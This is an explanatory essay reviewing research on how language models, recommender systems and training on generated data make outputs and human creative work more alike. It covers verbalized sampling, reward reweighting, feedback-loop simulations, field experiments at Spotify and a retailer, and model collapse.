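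For jokes, almost all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities made more difference for poems and stories.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which judged quality, rated poems from the basic method about as good as those from other prompts. Across the tests, its ratings showed some loss of quality with the basic method, but less in larger models. Asking the model to think step by step before listing its answers removed the loss in larger models and sometimes gave better results than the ordinary prompt.

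Verbalized sampling also works on a model after preference training. When researchers asked Tülu 3 for one poem at a time, its variety score fell from 20.8% after imitation training to 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, the score stayed at around 30%, compared with 45.4% for the pretrained model. Much of the lost variety must therefore still be in the model, though ordinary requests seldom bring it out. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changes at the time of use can't fix the problem alone, but the change they tested, stopping the model from reasoning before it answered, is a much narrower intervention.

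A simpler prompt may work as well as verbalized sampling. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with asking a model to list every answer it could, using simple questions with many correct answers. After 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities with the simple request and 77.6% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters covered 92.4% and 89.3%, respectively. Naming every US state is a different task from writing five good poems, so these results need not contradict those for poetry.

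Rewording a request for a single answer has a smaller effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers the researchers could classify, but the number of different ideas didn't change significantly.

### Training that keeps rare answers

A prompt helps only people who know to use it, although a company can add one that users don't see. Developers can also change the training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the ordinary goal of maximising average reward itself narrows a model's range of answers, and that the KL penalty only resists this narrowing. The paper proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it.

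Suppose two equally good slogans each earn a reward of 1, but the model writes one 90% of the time and the other 10%. Dividing each reward by its slogan's probability gives about 1.1 for the common slogan and 10 for the rare one, so training pushes the model towards the rare one until the split is even. If the slogans earned 3 and 1, the split would be 75:25, because each slogan's share ends up proportional to its reward.

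That rule suits tasks in which bad answers get no reward. If one brilliant slogan had a reward of 1 and a thousand dull ones had a reward of 0.5 each, the brilliant one would appear only about 0.2% of the time. To make it more common, a developer would need a reward that drops sharply for mediocre work, or a KL penalty towards a model that rarely produces mediocre work. *PRISM* (2026) surveys other methods, which add a separate reward for differing from the model's other answers.

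### When agreement is right

Agreement between models is often a good sign, as when five chatbots all say that 17 times 3 is 51. A pretrained model's answers vary partly because many of them are wrong. On a set of school maths problems, the pretrained OLMo 3 was right 56% of the time and the Think version 93%, so some of the variety was lost because the Think version made fewer mistakes.

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety again among correct answers only, to separate the loss of wrong answers from the loss of valid ones. On short programming tasks, 38% of the lost variety remained missing, so most of the loss came from removing wrong programs. On requests with checkable conditions, such as a required format, 83.4% remained missing. These requests usually have many valid answers, and the model had stopped giving most of them.

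Full post-training reduced the variety of OLMo 3's stories, even though fiction has no wrong answers to remove. The pretrained version produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories in 16 attempts, while both fully post-trained versions produced about 2.6. A language model acting as judge still preferred the fully post-trained versions' stories to the pretrained version's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all the variety, but the judge preferred its stories to the pretrained version's only about half the time.

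Post-training can make each story better but also make the stories more alike, and whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how many people ask. A parent who wants one bedtime story about a bear is better off with the post-trained model, and won't see the nearly identical stories other families got. A magazine that receives 500 of those stories has a problem with repetition, even if each one is better than what the pretrained model would have written.

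People disagree about whether questions about contested values have one right answer, so these questions don't fit neatly into either group. The Think version lost 78% of its variety on a set of such questions, more than on most other tasks. The missing answers may have included incoherent or offensive ones as well as views that many people hold, and a developer can't distinguish between them using an embedding score.

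## What do recommender systems show about homogenisation?

Recommender systems can make people's choices more alike, though how much depends on the system, the baseline and the measure of variety. In several studies, recommendations led each person to spread their choices more evenly while the population concentrated on fewer items, but an experiment at Spotify found the reverse. Field experiments are usually short, so most evidence on long-term effects comes from simulations.

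### How the feedback loop works

A recommender system uses a log of past choices to predict what each person will choose next, and puts the most likely items at the top of their screen. People then choose mostly from the items near the top. The platform adds these choices to the log and retrains the system on it, so each round of recommendations shapes the data for the next.

A recommender system's log shows what people chose, but not what they would have chosen from a different list. Suppose two new songs are equally good, and by chance one gets 11 of the first 20 plays. The system puts that song first, and listeners pick whichever song comes first 70% of the time. After another 100 plays the totals are 81 and 39, so the leader's share has risen from 55% to 67.5%. Its share will keep rising towards 70%. Someone reading only the log would conclude that people prefer that song.

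Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when developers keep retraining on such data. Their 100 simulated people had fixed tastes. Each person chose exactly one item per round and never chose the same item twice, while ten new items joined the catalogue every round. People knew nearly all of an item's value to them in advance (98% on average), but they also favoured items near the top of the list. Each person chose the item with the highest

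known value × n^(−0.8)

where n is the item's position. The tenth item therefore had to look about 6.3 times as valuable as the first to win.

The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender. One recommended whatever was popular, one matched items to a person's interests, one used the choices of a person's friends, and one inferred tastes from patterns in everybody's choices. They compared these with random recommendations and with an "ideal" system that knew everyone's true tastes. Some similarity is good, because two people who love crime novels should read some of the same books. Only similarity beyond what the ideal system produces counts as a problem.

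Chaney and colleagues measured similarity with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two people have both chosen divided by the number that at least one of them has chosen. If two people choose ten items each and five are the same, the index is 5/15, or 0.33. When the researchers trained each system once, people with similar tastes became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations, and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained the systems every round for 90 rounds, similarity rose above the ideal level and kept rising, but people got no more value from their choices. This happened with all four recommenders. Randomly paired people also became too similar, most of all when the system recommended popular items.

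The simulation shows that retraining can homogenise behaviour even when tastes never change, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect on a real platform, where people get bored, follow a friend's advice or close the app. Chaney and colleagues argue that boredom would increase the harm, because a collection of similar items is less useful than a varied one. But bored people might also look elsewhere, which would weaken the feedback loop. The researchers also tried weighting some choices more heavily in training, to correct for what people had been shown. In this preliminary test, the correction could both reduce homogenisation and increase value, so developers may be able to retrain often without making people's behaviour more alike.

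### Wider for each person, narrower for everyone

Chaney and colleagues measured how much people's choices overlapped. Other researchers have measured individual and collective diversity separately. In *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (2009), Fleder and Hosanagar argued that a recommender can raise individual diversity while lowering collective diversity, because it often introduces everyone to the same new products.

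Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, found this split in a simulation built on the Amazon purchase histories of 2,191 American shoppers. They simulated two years of shopping and retrained the recommender every month. For each purchase, a shopper either took something from a list of 20 recommendations or chose independently. The researchers varied the share of purchases that came from recommendations (their "adoption rate") from zero to 100% and compared the results after the two years.

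They measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over all items and close to 1 when a single item dominates. As adoption rose from zero to 100%, the average individual coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, so individuals' purchases became more evenly spread on average. With most recommenders, the collective coefficient rose, by up to 28%, as demand concentrated on fewer items.

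One recommender, LightGCN, shows how both can happen together. At full adoption it recommended only the 20 most popular items, and shoppers spread their purchases among those. The average similarity between shoppers more than doubled. The split was common in these simulations, but NeuMF, the recommender that predicted purchases most accurately, was an exception. It increased individual diversity the most, left collective diversity roughly unchanged, and made shoppers up to 33% less similar.

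The individual result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers calculated each person's coefficient only over the items that person had bought, so a lower score means more even purchases, but not necessarily more kinds of purchase. Someone who buys coffee 50 times and vitamins 50 times scores 0, which counts as perfectly diverse, while someone who buys coffee ten times and ten other things once each scores 0.41. The "items" also seem to be product categories, such as vitamins, so the simulation can't show whether everyone bought the same brand.

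### The same simulation over time

Four months later, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) reconsidered the result in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*. They added music listening data from Last.fm, with 366 users and 9,254 artists, and followed diversity month by month because they thought comparing only the final results could hide earlier changes. They also changed some of the recommenders and the rule for selecting Amazon shoppers, so the new Amazon results don't exactly repeat the old ones.

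The final results still showed a split between individual and collective diversity on Amazon, though the individual gains were smaller and some recommenders reduced individual diversity at intermediate adoption rates. On Last.fm, individual diversity rose sharply with the adoption rate, while collective diversity changed little. But when the researchers held the adoption rate constant, individual diversity fell steadily over time on both platforms. They concluded that the apparent increase was "illusory".

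That conclusion is too strong. The 2025 paper compared people who followed more recommendations with those who followed fewer, whereas the new analysis compared the same people at the start and end of two years. Someone who takes up jogging at 50 will probably still be slower at 70, but that doesn't show jogging slowed them down. On Last.fm, the simulated listeners who followed the most recommendations still had the most even listening at the end.

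Individual diversity also fell when nobody followed recommendations (an adoption rate of zero), so the recommender can't have caused that decline. The cause may be the rule for independent choices, which takes 80% of the options from items that are already popular or that the person has already chosen. The measure may also rise because histories get longer. Someone who always divides their purchases 50:30:20 among three items might score 0 after buying one of each, but would score 0.2 after 100 purchases without changing their habits.

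On Amazon, three of the recommenders more than doubled the similarity between shoppers when adoption went from zero to 100%, but the largest increase on Last.fm was about 15%. Last.fm listeners had far more items to choose from, and the most popular tracks gained plays mainly because existing listeners repeated them. A recommender that homogenises shopping may therefore do little to homogenise music listening.

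### What happened to real customers

Field experiments don't rely on assumed rules about how people choose. *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?* (Lee and Hosanagar, 2019) compared "customers who bought this also bought" recommendations with no recommendations at a large North American retailer with about 1.1 million users and 82,290 products. The recommendations concentrated sales on fewer products, especially when they were based on purchases rather than page views. But each customer's purchases became more diverse or stayed about the same.

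*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) found the opposite at Spotify. For two weeks in 2019, Spotify showed a row of ten recommended podcasts to 852,937 subscribers who had never streamed a podcast. One randomly chosen group saw podcasts chosen by a model that used their music listening, age and other personal details. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their age group, gender and country.

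Personalisation increased podcast streams by 28.9%, mainly because more people tried a podcast at all. Among those who did, the average diversity of one person's listening was 11.5% lower. Holtz and colleagues measured this with Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ s · ln(s)

where s is the share of a person's streams in each category, such as comedy or true crime. Someone who listens to a single category scores 0, and someone who divides their time equally between two scores 0.69. Differences between people, by contrast, rose by 6.0%. Personalisation had given each listener a narrower range but made listeners less like one another.

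The figure for individual diversity doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation on people's listening, because personalisation also attracted people who would otherwise have streamed nothing, and they may have had narrower tastes. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast either way, and still found a fall in diversity. The category labels add some uncertainty, because a person who streams one podcast gets a diversity score of 0 if it has one label and 0.69 if it has two.

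| Study | What it compared | Diversity within a person | Diversity across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Hosanagar, field experiment | Recommendations with none | Same or higher | Lower |
| Holtz and colleagues, field experiment | Personalised with popular recommendations | Lower | Higher |
| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2025 simulation | More with less use of recommendations | Higher | Lower with most recommenders |
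| Barlacchi and colleagues, 2026 simulation | Later with earlier months | Lower | Lower |

The two field experiments may have had different results partly because their control groups differed. Spotify's control group saw lists of popular podcasts, which encouraged people to listen to the same things, so almost any personalisation would make listeners differ more. The retailer's control group saw no recommendations and found products in their own ways, so adding "also bought" suggestions could make customers' choices more similar.

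Holtz and colleagues also point to differences in the settings, the algorithms and the measures. Suppose a service recommends one hit crime podcast to every crime fan and one hit comedy to every comedy fan. A measure based on categories, like Spotify's, would show two clearly different groups of listeners, while a measure based on sales would show that two podcasts had all the plays. Both results would be correct, but the second would matter more to a comedian whose show nobody hears.

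Neither result shows what repeated retraining does. Spotify calculated its recommendations before the experiment and didn't update them, so Holtz and colleagues tested personalisation without a feedback loop. In parts of the app that Spotify hadn't changed, personalisation raised streams by 10.5% and lowered individual diversity by 3.3%, which suggests that recommendations can influence what people look for on their own.

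Holtz and colleagues also cite an observational study of Spotify by Anderson and others, which found that listening people chose for themselves was more diverse than listening driven by algorithms. People who broadened their listening did so by relying less on algorithms, and people with diverse habits were less likely to leave the service. They may have stayed because people with broad interests are keener on music. But if diversity itself makes people stay, a company whose recommendations increase streams but make listening less diverse could later lose subscribers.

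### When creators adapt to the ranking

Creators change what they make when they learn what a platform rewards, but the simulations above assume that the supply of items does not depend on the ranking. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier model this response mathematically. In their model, creators compete for engagement, and each chooses how much to invest in quality and how much in gaming tricks such as clickbait. The researchers look for an equilibrium, where no creator could do better by changing only their own choices.

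In the model, ranking by engagement encourages both quality and clickbait, and content with more of one tends to have more of the other, plausibly because readers tolerate an exaggerated headline only if the article is good enough. The researchers found the same correlation in Twitter data, which supports this part of the model, though skilled creators might just be good at both.

Making clickbait harder to produce can reduce the average quality of what people consume. If creators use quality to make up for annoying tricks, they need less quality when they use fewer tricks. Readers might still be better off, since they would put up with less clickbait.

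In the model, ranking by engagement can also leave users worse off than random recommendations. Suppose a plain article is worth 1 to a reader. Competition for clicks leads creators to add research worth another 2, along with tricks that subtract 2.5 by wasting the reader's time and irritating them, so the article is now worth 0.5. With random recommendations, neither research nor tricks would bring a creator more readers, so creators would go back to plain articles worth 1. With other numbers, engagement ranking would be better for readers, so the result doesn't show how often it leaves them worse off.

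Even a platform that cares only about engagement may do better by ranking on quality, because creators then have a reason to invest in quality instead of tricks. But quality is hard to measure, so the platform would need a proxy, and creators would have a reason to game that too.

The model shows why an experiment with a fixed catalogue could miss part of a recommender's effect, although it concerns quality and clickbait and doesn't directly show whether creators' work becomes more alike. Holtz and colleagues suggest that audience diversity could influence whether producers make many cheap niche shows or a few expensive ones with mass appeal. If recommendations drew everyone to the same hits, niche producers might give up, and the loss of variety would remain even if the platform later changed its ranking.

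### Recommenders that generate codes or titles

Some newer recommenders use the same kind of model as a chatbot to generate recommendations, but most of them still recommend existing items. Developers give each item a sequence of codes. The first code might stand for a broad group, such as board games, and later codes narrow it down. The recommender generates one code at a time, and the platform looks up the item that matches the sequence.

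Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, compared two generative recommenders, TIGER and OneRec, with two conventional ones, SASRec and Mamba4Rec. They used Amazon data to simulate about 4,900 customers for office products and about 19,400 for toys. In each of 15 rounds, each recommender offered every customer five items, a language model playing the customer picked one, and the researchers retrained the recommender on the results.

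The table shows how similar the lists offered to different customers were after the last round, measured by the Jaccard index, and how concentrated toy recommendations were before and after retraining.

| Recommender | Similarity, office products | Similarity, toys | Gini coefficient for toys, first to last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec (conventional) | 0.223 | 0.050 | 0.598 to 0.907 |
| Mamba4Rec (conventional) | 0.138 | 0.037 | 0.569 to 0.760 |
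| TIGER (generates codes) | 0.108 | 0.014 | 0.933 to 0.970 |
| OneRec (generates codes) | 0.064 | 0.057 | 0.903 to 0.916 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generating codes generally slows homogenisation, but the advantage depends on the data and the measure. The office results support their conclusion, whereas for toys OneRec ended with the most similar lists. Both code-generating recommenders also finished with more concentrated toy recommendations than the conventional ones, although most of that concentration was there from the start.

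The codes also show narrowing that a list of products could hide. When TIGER recommended office products, the ten most common first codes accounted for 27% of recommendations in the first round and 87% in the last. The final codes lost much less variety, so TIGER was still recommending different items, but from fewer broad groups. Larger versions of OneRec kept more codes in use when recommending toys, although Yang and colleagues tested only three sizes.

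These results come from a single run of each set-up, with no check that the simulated customers behaved like real ones. The simulated customers also had to choose one of the five items every time and couldn't search for anything else. Real customers can choose nothing or search for other items, which may make the loop weaker than it was here.

Other generative recommenders write the title of the next item instead of a code. For *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 20 million browsing sessions from the Japanese news service Nikkei. The model was given an article's title and had to write the title of the article a reader would open next. For 193,815 starting titles, Ishihara compared the model's answer with the article that readers had most often opened next. These most common choices included 101,026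 different articles, while the model produced only 20,689 different titles.

Ishihara suggests that the model had memorised popular titles. When many people read an article, its title appears many times in the training data, and the model becomes more likely to repeat it after unrelated articles. For example, the model produced the same headline, about whether a decision was really one's own, after articles on holiday travel in China and job cuts at Twitter. It wrote that headline 25,840 times, with a garbled ending that didn't match the real article.

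The data fit this explanation only moderately well. Titles that had appeared more often were reproduced more closely (correlation 0.30–0.33), and the model wrote closely reproduced titles more often (correlation 0.20–0.31). A correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Some of the narrowing may also be sensible prediction. If only two people read an article, what they opened next is largely chance, so a popular story may be the best guess for a third reader.

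Ishihara also trained a version on data in which no target title appeared twice. This version produced 39,479 different titles, nearly twice as many as before, but exact matches with readers' choices fell from 2,461 to 81. The titles also became more similar in meaning. Removing the duplicates left only about a hundredth of the training data, so the test can't separate the effect of less repetition from that of less data. Ishihara didn't use the model to recommend articles to readers, so the study did not test whether its repeated titles would attract more clicks and then return as training data.

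### From choosing items to making them

The gap in the log also affects models that make new content, because nobody can click on an advert that a company never showed them. A generator that learns from clicks may therefore keep producing a style that succeeded partly because it got more views. Showing the training videos at random, as ByteDance did, reduces this problem. Ishihara's results suggest that a generator can also carry over popularity by repeating a phrase just because it appeared often in the training data.

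How varied generated content looks also depends on what it is compared with. A service that makes one style of video for each of ten groups of viewers would look varied compared with a service that shows everyone the same hit, but it might look uniform compared with the work of thousands of human creators.

Counting shared items doesn't work when every item is new. If a million people each get a slightly different video of a kitten falling off a sofa, no two have watched the same item, so the Jaccard index is 0. Researchers would have to measure how similar the videos are, and would again have to decide how much similarity to expect from two videos on the same subject.

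A recommender also leaves unpopular items in the catalogue, where someone can still search for them. If a generator stops producing a style, nothing new in that style will appear unless a user knows to ask for it or a person makes it. But a generator might make a podcast for a Welsh-speaking beekeeper when nobody else has. That could increase collective diversity in a way that no recommender can, since recommenders only select from what already exists.

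New items entered Chaney and colleagues' simulation at the same rate whatever the recommender did. In a feed of generated content, the new items would come from a model that may be learning from earlier output, which adds the risk of model collapse. To test this feedback loop directly, a company could randomly assign viewers to two feeds of generated video, retrain one feed's generator on viewers' responses every month and leave the other's unchanged. After a year, it could compare the two groups by how varied each viewer's videos were and how much the videos differed between viewers.

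## Does generated content make human work and later models more alike?

People who write with a model tend to produce slightly more similar work than people who write without one, although a few experiments have found no effect or the reverse. When two models repeatedly work from each other's output, they drift towards stock scenes even without retraining. Training new models on generated content can also make rare material disappear from their output, mainly when developers discard the original human work.

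### Story ideas from GPT-4

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) provides early evidence from an experiment in which 293 people in the UK each wrote an eight-sentence adventure story for teenagers and young adults, set at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. One group wrote alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. The writers couldn't change the prompt, which was the same for everyone with the same setting.

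Another 600 people then rated the stories from 1 to 9 without knowing which writers had received help. Access to one idea raised novelty ratings by 5.4% and usefulness ratings, which included whether a publisher might want the story, by 3.7%. With five ideas, the gains were 8.1% and 9.0%. Most of the benefit went to writers who had done poorly on a test of naming ten unrelated words, while the best performers gained almost nothing.

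Doshi and Hauser measured similarity by comparing each story's embedding with the average embedding of the other stories in its group. On a scale from 0 to 100, similarity rose by 0.87 points with one idea and 0.72 points with five. They express these increases as 10.7% and 8.9% of the 8.1-point range among unaided stories. But a range depends on only the two most extreme stories, and a reader comparing two stories would probably not notice a shift of less than a point.

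Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer gains by using the model but the collection of stories becomes less varied. In MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity*, they and their co-authors report the same pattern in caption contests and collaborative storytelling. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled 100 comparisons of people and models. It found little or no overall difference in creative performance but a clear advantage for people in creative writing, so the higher ratings don't mean that models write better stories than people.

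The loss of variety looks larger when the model writes the whole text. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites work by Moon, Green and Kushlev, who found that human essays added two to eight times as much to a collection's variety as essays by GPT-4.

Counting unique ideas instead of averaging similarity produces some of the most striking figures. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that in one set of toy designs, only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of people's. This was the most extreme case in the reanalysis it describes. An idea counts as unique only if no other idea in the set is too similar to it, so even a fairly small chance of overlap can leave hardly any unique ideas in a large set. For example, if any two ideas in a set of 100 have a 2.8% chance of matching, only about 6% of the ideas will match none of the other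 99.

### Indian and American writers

A model that finishes people's sentences can affect their style as well as their ideas. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 118 people who had always lived in either India or the United States. Each wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking their boss for two weeks off. A randomly chosen group saw GPT-4o suggestions of up to ten words as they typed, and could accept one by pressing a key.

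Indians and Americans both wrote faster with suggestions. The average time per text fell from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35%) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30%), but chance could easily explain the difference between the two percentages. Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because they gained more speed per accepted suggestion. Indians accepted 25% of suggestions and Americans 19%, and Indians edited suggestions in slightly more of their texts.

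The average similarity between Indian and American texts rose from 0.48 to 0.54 when both groups had AI suggestions. To find out whose style had moved, the researchers compared each group's AI-assisted texts with the other group's unaided ones. Indian texts moved towards American ones by 0.22 standard deviations, while American texts moved towards Indian ones by 0.12. Indians also let the model write more of the text (53% of the characters, compared with 42% for Americans), which may explain part of the gap. The significance tests overstate how certain the result is, because they treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although only 118 people wrote them.

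The researchers also trained a simple program to guess a writer's country from the text. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% without suggestions to 83.5% with them. On the emails alone it fell from 82.9% to 60%, so the change went beyond Indians mentioning fewer Indian dishes or festivals. Correcting grammar doesn't seem to explain the drop either, because suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups.

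Some of the lost detail is visible in the texts. Indians writing alone about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those with the model's suggestions tended to write about sweets, gifts and family gatherings. The model's first suggestion for a favourite food was always pizza or sushi. None of the 24 Indians writing alone chose sushi, but it appeared in three texts by the 36 with suggestions, which is too few to show that the model changed anybody's taste.

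### After people stop using the tool

If people were only copying suggestions, their work should become varied again once the suggestions stop. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested this with 61 students in *When ChatGPT is gone*. Each day for seven days, the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and proposed new features for a product. About half of them used ChatGPT from day two to day six, and everyone worked without it on the first and last days.

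The ChatGPT group did better while they had the tool, but most of their advantage had disappeared by day seven. The similarity among their ideas lasted longer. When the students listed uses for a sponge a month later, the average similarity was 0.39 in the former ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other group, although they had started at 0.35 and 0.36. Perhaps the students had picked up ChatGPT's way of approaching such tasks. But 31 people is a small sample. Liu and colleagues also write that novelty didn't differ on day 30, while one of their tables shows a significant advantage for the former ChatGPT users.

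*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) also found that participants who received idea-generating strategies from a language model produced less varied sets of ideas, both while using it and afterwards. In the later test without the model, people who had never had its help did better than those who had.

De Rooij and Biskjaer combined 61 results from 19 studies. They describe the overall effect as small but statistically significant in their preprint, *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (2026), and report it as 0.334 standard deviations in the conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen score from people using AI will be higher than one from people working alone about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

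*Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport. Comparisons of essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common also showed a small effect, but they can't rule out other causes, such as a new event that everyone wanted to write about. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs that the effect continues after people stop using AI, but both this result and the one on published work depend on only a few studies.

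### Groups that became more varied

AI ideas can also make a group's work more diverse. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024), Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues showed more than 800 people ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants, then asked each person for an idea of their own. Seeing many AI ideas increased the variety of the group's ideas and how quickly that variety changed, while seeing only a few made no difference. Individual ideas didn't become more creative in either case.

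*The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2025) followed stories over repeated rounds in networks of people, AI models, or both. The AI-only networks began with the most varied stories but gradually lost variety. The mixed networks began with about as much variety as the human-only ones, gained the most, and finished as the most diverse.

These results are compatible with Doshi and Hauser's if the effect depends on whether AI ideas add to people's own ideas or replace them. Ten friends planning a party might each have a different theme in mind. If a chatbot suggests a pirate party and they add it to the list, they have eleven themes to choose from. If each friend instead asks the chatbot privately and adopts its answer, all ten may propose a pirate party.

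Varying the chatbot's suggestions might also help. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) extended Doshi and Hauser's experiment with 300 story plots from ten AI personas. Writers who received these plots produced stories about as varied as those by people working alone, and possibly more varied when they saw only one plot. Since the original effect was less than one point, an experiment could easily miss a loss of variety that small. Still, the result suggests that giving everyone the same prompt caused at least some of the original effect.

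Using several models may help less. *IDEAFix* (2026) found that specific briefs and prompts made individual ideas more novel, but ideas from different models still clustered together and leaned heavily towards digital technology. *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026) tested a technique for moving a model's text away from the consensus. It increased variety by 85–167%, depending on the task, and 11 of 16 regular AI users said they would use its strongest setting for multiple tasks, compared with three for the ordinary systems. The increase was measured in the model's text, not in what people went on to write with it.

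The experiments may also exaggerate how readily people accept suggestions. A novelist trying to stand out has a reason to reject the first suggestion, but *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that participants without a reason to do well may take it just to finish sooner.

Most of these experiments left a person in charge of the final text. Companies could instead hand most of the work to models and keep a person for one step. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) reports that researchers have rarely studied this arrangement.

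### Pictures described and redrawn

In *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025) removed people from the process altogether. They gave a short scene description to the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, had a second model, LLaVA, describe the picture in at most 50 words, and used that description as the next prompt. Each of the 700 runs repeated this cycle 100 times, starting from one of 100 very different prompts at one of seven levels of randomness.

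The pictures soon lost their original subjects. One run began with a prime minister worrying over strategy documents, moved to people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. Hintze and colleagues sorted the final descriptions into 12 groups, including stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and palatial interiors, and called the pictures "visual elevator music". More randomness made the descriptions vary more between steps but didn't prevent the drift. The researchers saw similar drift with other combinations of four image generators and four describing models.

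Neither model learned anything during these runs, so retraining can't explain the result. A 50-word description leaves out most of a picture, and the image generator fills the gaps with whatever usually goes with those words. If a description mentions a man, papers and bookshelves but leaves out that he is prime minister, the next picture is likely to show an ordinary reader in a library. The next description is based on that picture, so it won't mention a prime minister.

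Common scenes last longer because they are more likely to survive each round of this process, and a small difference in survival per round becomes a large difference in where the runs end up. If a picture of the prime minister had a 20% chance of turning into a library in each round, and a library had only a 1% chance of turning back, about 86% of runs that started with the prime minister would show a library after 10 rounds and 94% after 20. The share would then settle at about 95%, although the two probabilities never change.

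The choice of describing model accounted for 13.6% of the variation in how much the descriptions changed at each step, while the choice of image generator accounted for only 0.2%. This fits the idea that much of the detail is lost in the description. In Scimex's *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them*, Hintze attributes the convergence largely to the training data, which reflects what people usually photograph. In longer runs of up to 1,000 rounds, some pictures stayed the same for several hundred rounds, then suddenly switched to another generic motif.

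The figure of 12 motifs is uncertain. The same sorting method found roughly 15 to 20 groups among the 100 runs at a single level of randomness, and the full set of 700 pictures can't really contain fewer motifs than 100 of them do. Some groups are also very broad, such as natural landscapes and animals with dramatic lighting. Some starting prompts described things that are hard to draw, such as a book in a forgotten language, so the first picture was bound to leave something out.

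People show a similar drift when they pass stories along. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett had chains of people retell stories and redraw pictures from memory, and the versions moved towards what the participants already expected. Hintze and colleagues note that human drawings stay more varied when people can respond to one another, which their two models couldn't do.

### How rare stories disappear

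Training a new model on generated pictures or text can build the drift into the model. Shumailov and colleagues named this "model collapse" in 2023 and published their results in *Nature* in 2024 as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They found that models trained repeatedly on generated data lose rare content first and move towards what is most common. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes the collapse to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

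This can happen even if every model copies its training data perfectly, with no mistakes and no preference for the typical. Take a collection of 1,000 bedtime stories in which ten common plots appear 90 times each and another 100 plots appear once each. A model learns these proportions exactly and writes 1,000 new stories. Each one-off plot has a chance of one in a thousand of appearing in any new story, so the chance that it appears in none of them is

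0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

About 37 of the 100 one-off plots will therefore be missing from the new collection. If the next model learns only from those new stories, it can't bring the missing plots back, and it will lose some of the remaining one-off plots by chance. About 27 will be left after five rounds, and about 16 after ten. The ten common plots will almost certainly still be there.

On average, stories descended from the one-off plots still make up a tenth of the collection, because the plots that survive by luck become more common. A developer who tracked only that share could miss that other plots had disappeared. Real models would probably lose rare plots faster, since post-training often makes their most typical answers even more likely.

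### Keeping the originals

In the bedtime-story example, each generated collection replaces the one before. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024), a reply to the early warnings, reports that collapse no longer occurs when developers keep the original data and add the generated data to it. All 100 one-off plots would then stay in the training data, however many rounds followed.

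Keeping the data also limits the build-up of random errors. For a simple quantity, such as the average length of a story, each new collection of the same size adds some chance error. If the first model's error has a variance of 1, the variance after G collections is

replacing: G

accumulating: 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/G²

The second sum grows slowly because the newest of G collections makes up only 1/G of the data, so its error is weighted by 1/G and adds only 1/G² to the variance. After ten collections, the variance is 10 with replacement but 1.55 with accumulation. The second sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, the number in the title of *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024).

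*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) concluded that collapse generally persists when developers mix real and generated data, unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. It also found that collapse can be worse in larger models when the generated data differs substantially from real data. According to *Context Collapse* (2026), a review of the debate, even a generated share of 0.1% can be enough to stop a model from improving further.

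The two sides partly measure different things. Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested whether errors keep growing from one generation to the next. *Strong Model Collapse* tested whether a model does worse than one trained on the same amount of purely real data, so every generated example took the place of a real one. If generated data raises the error from 10 to 12 and the error then stays there, that counts as collapse under the second test but not the first.

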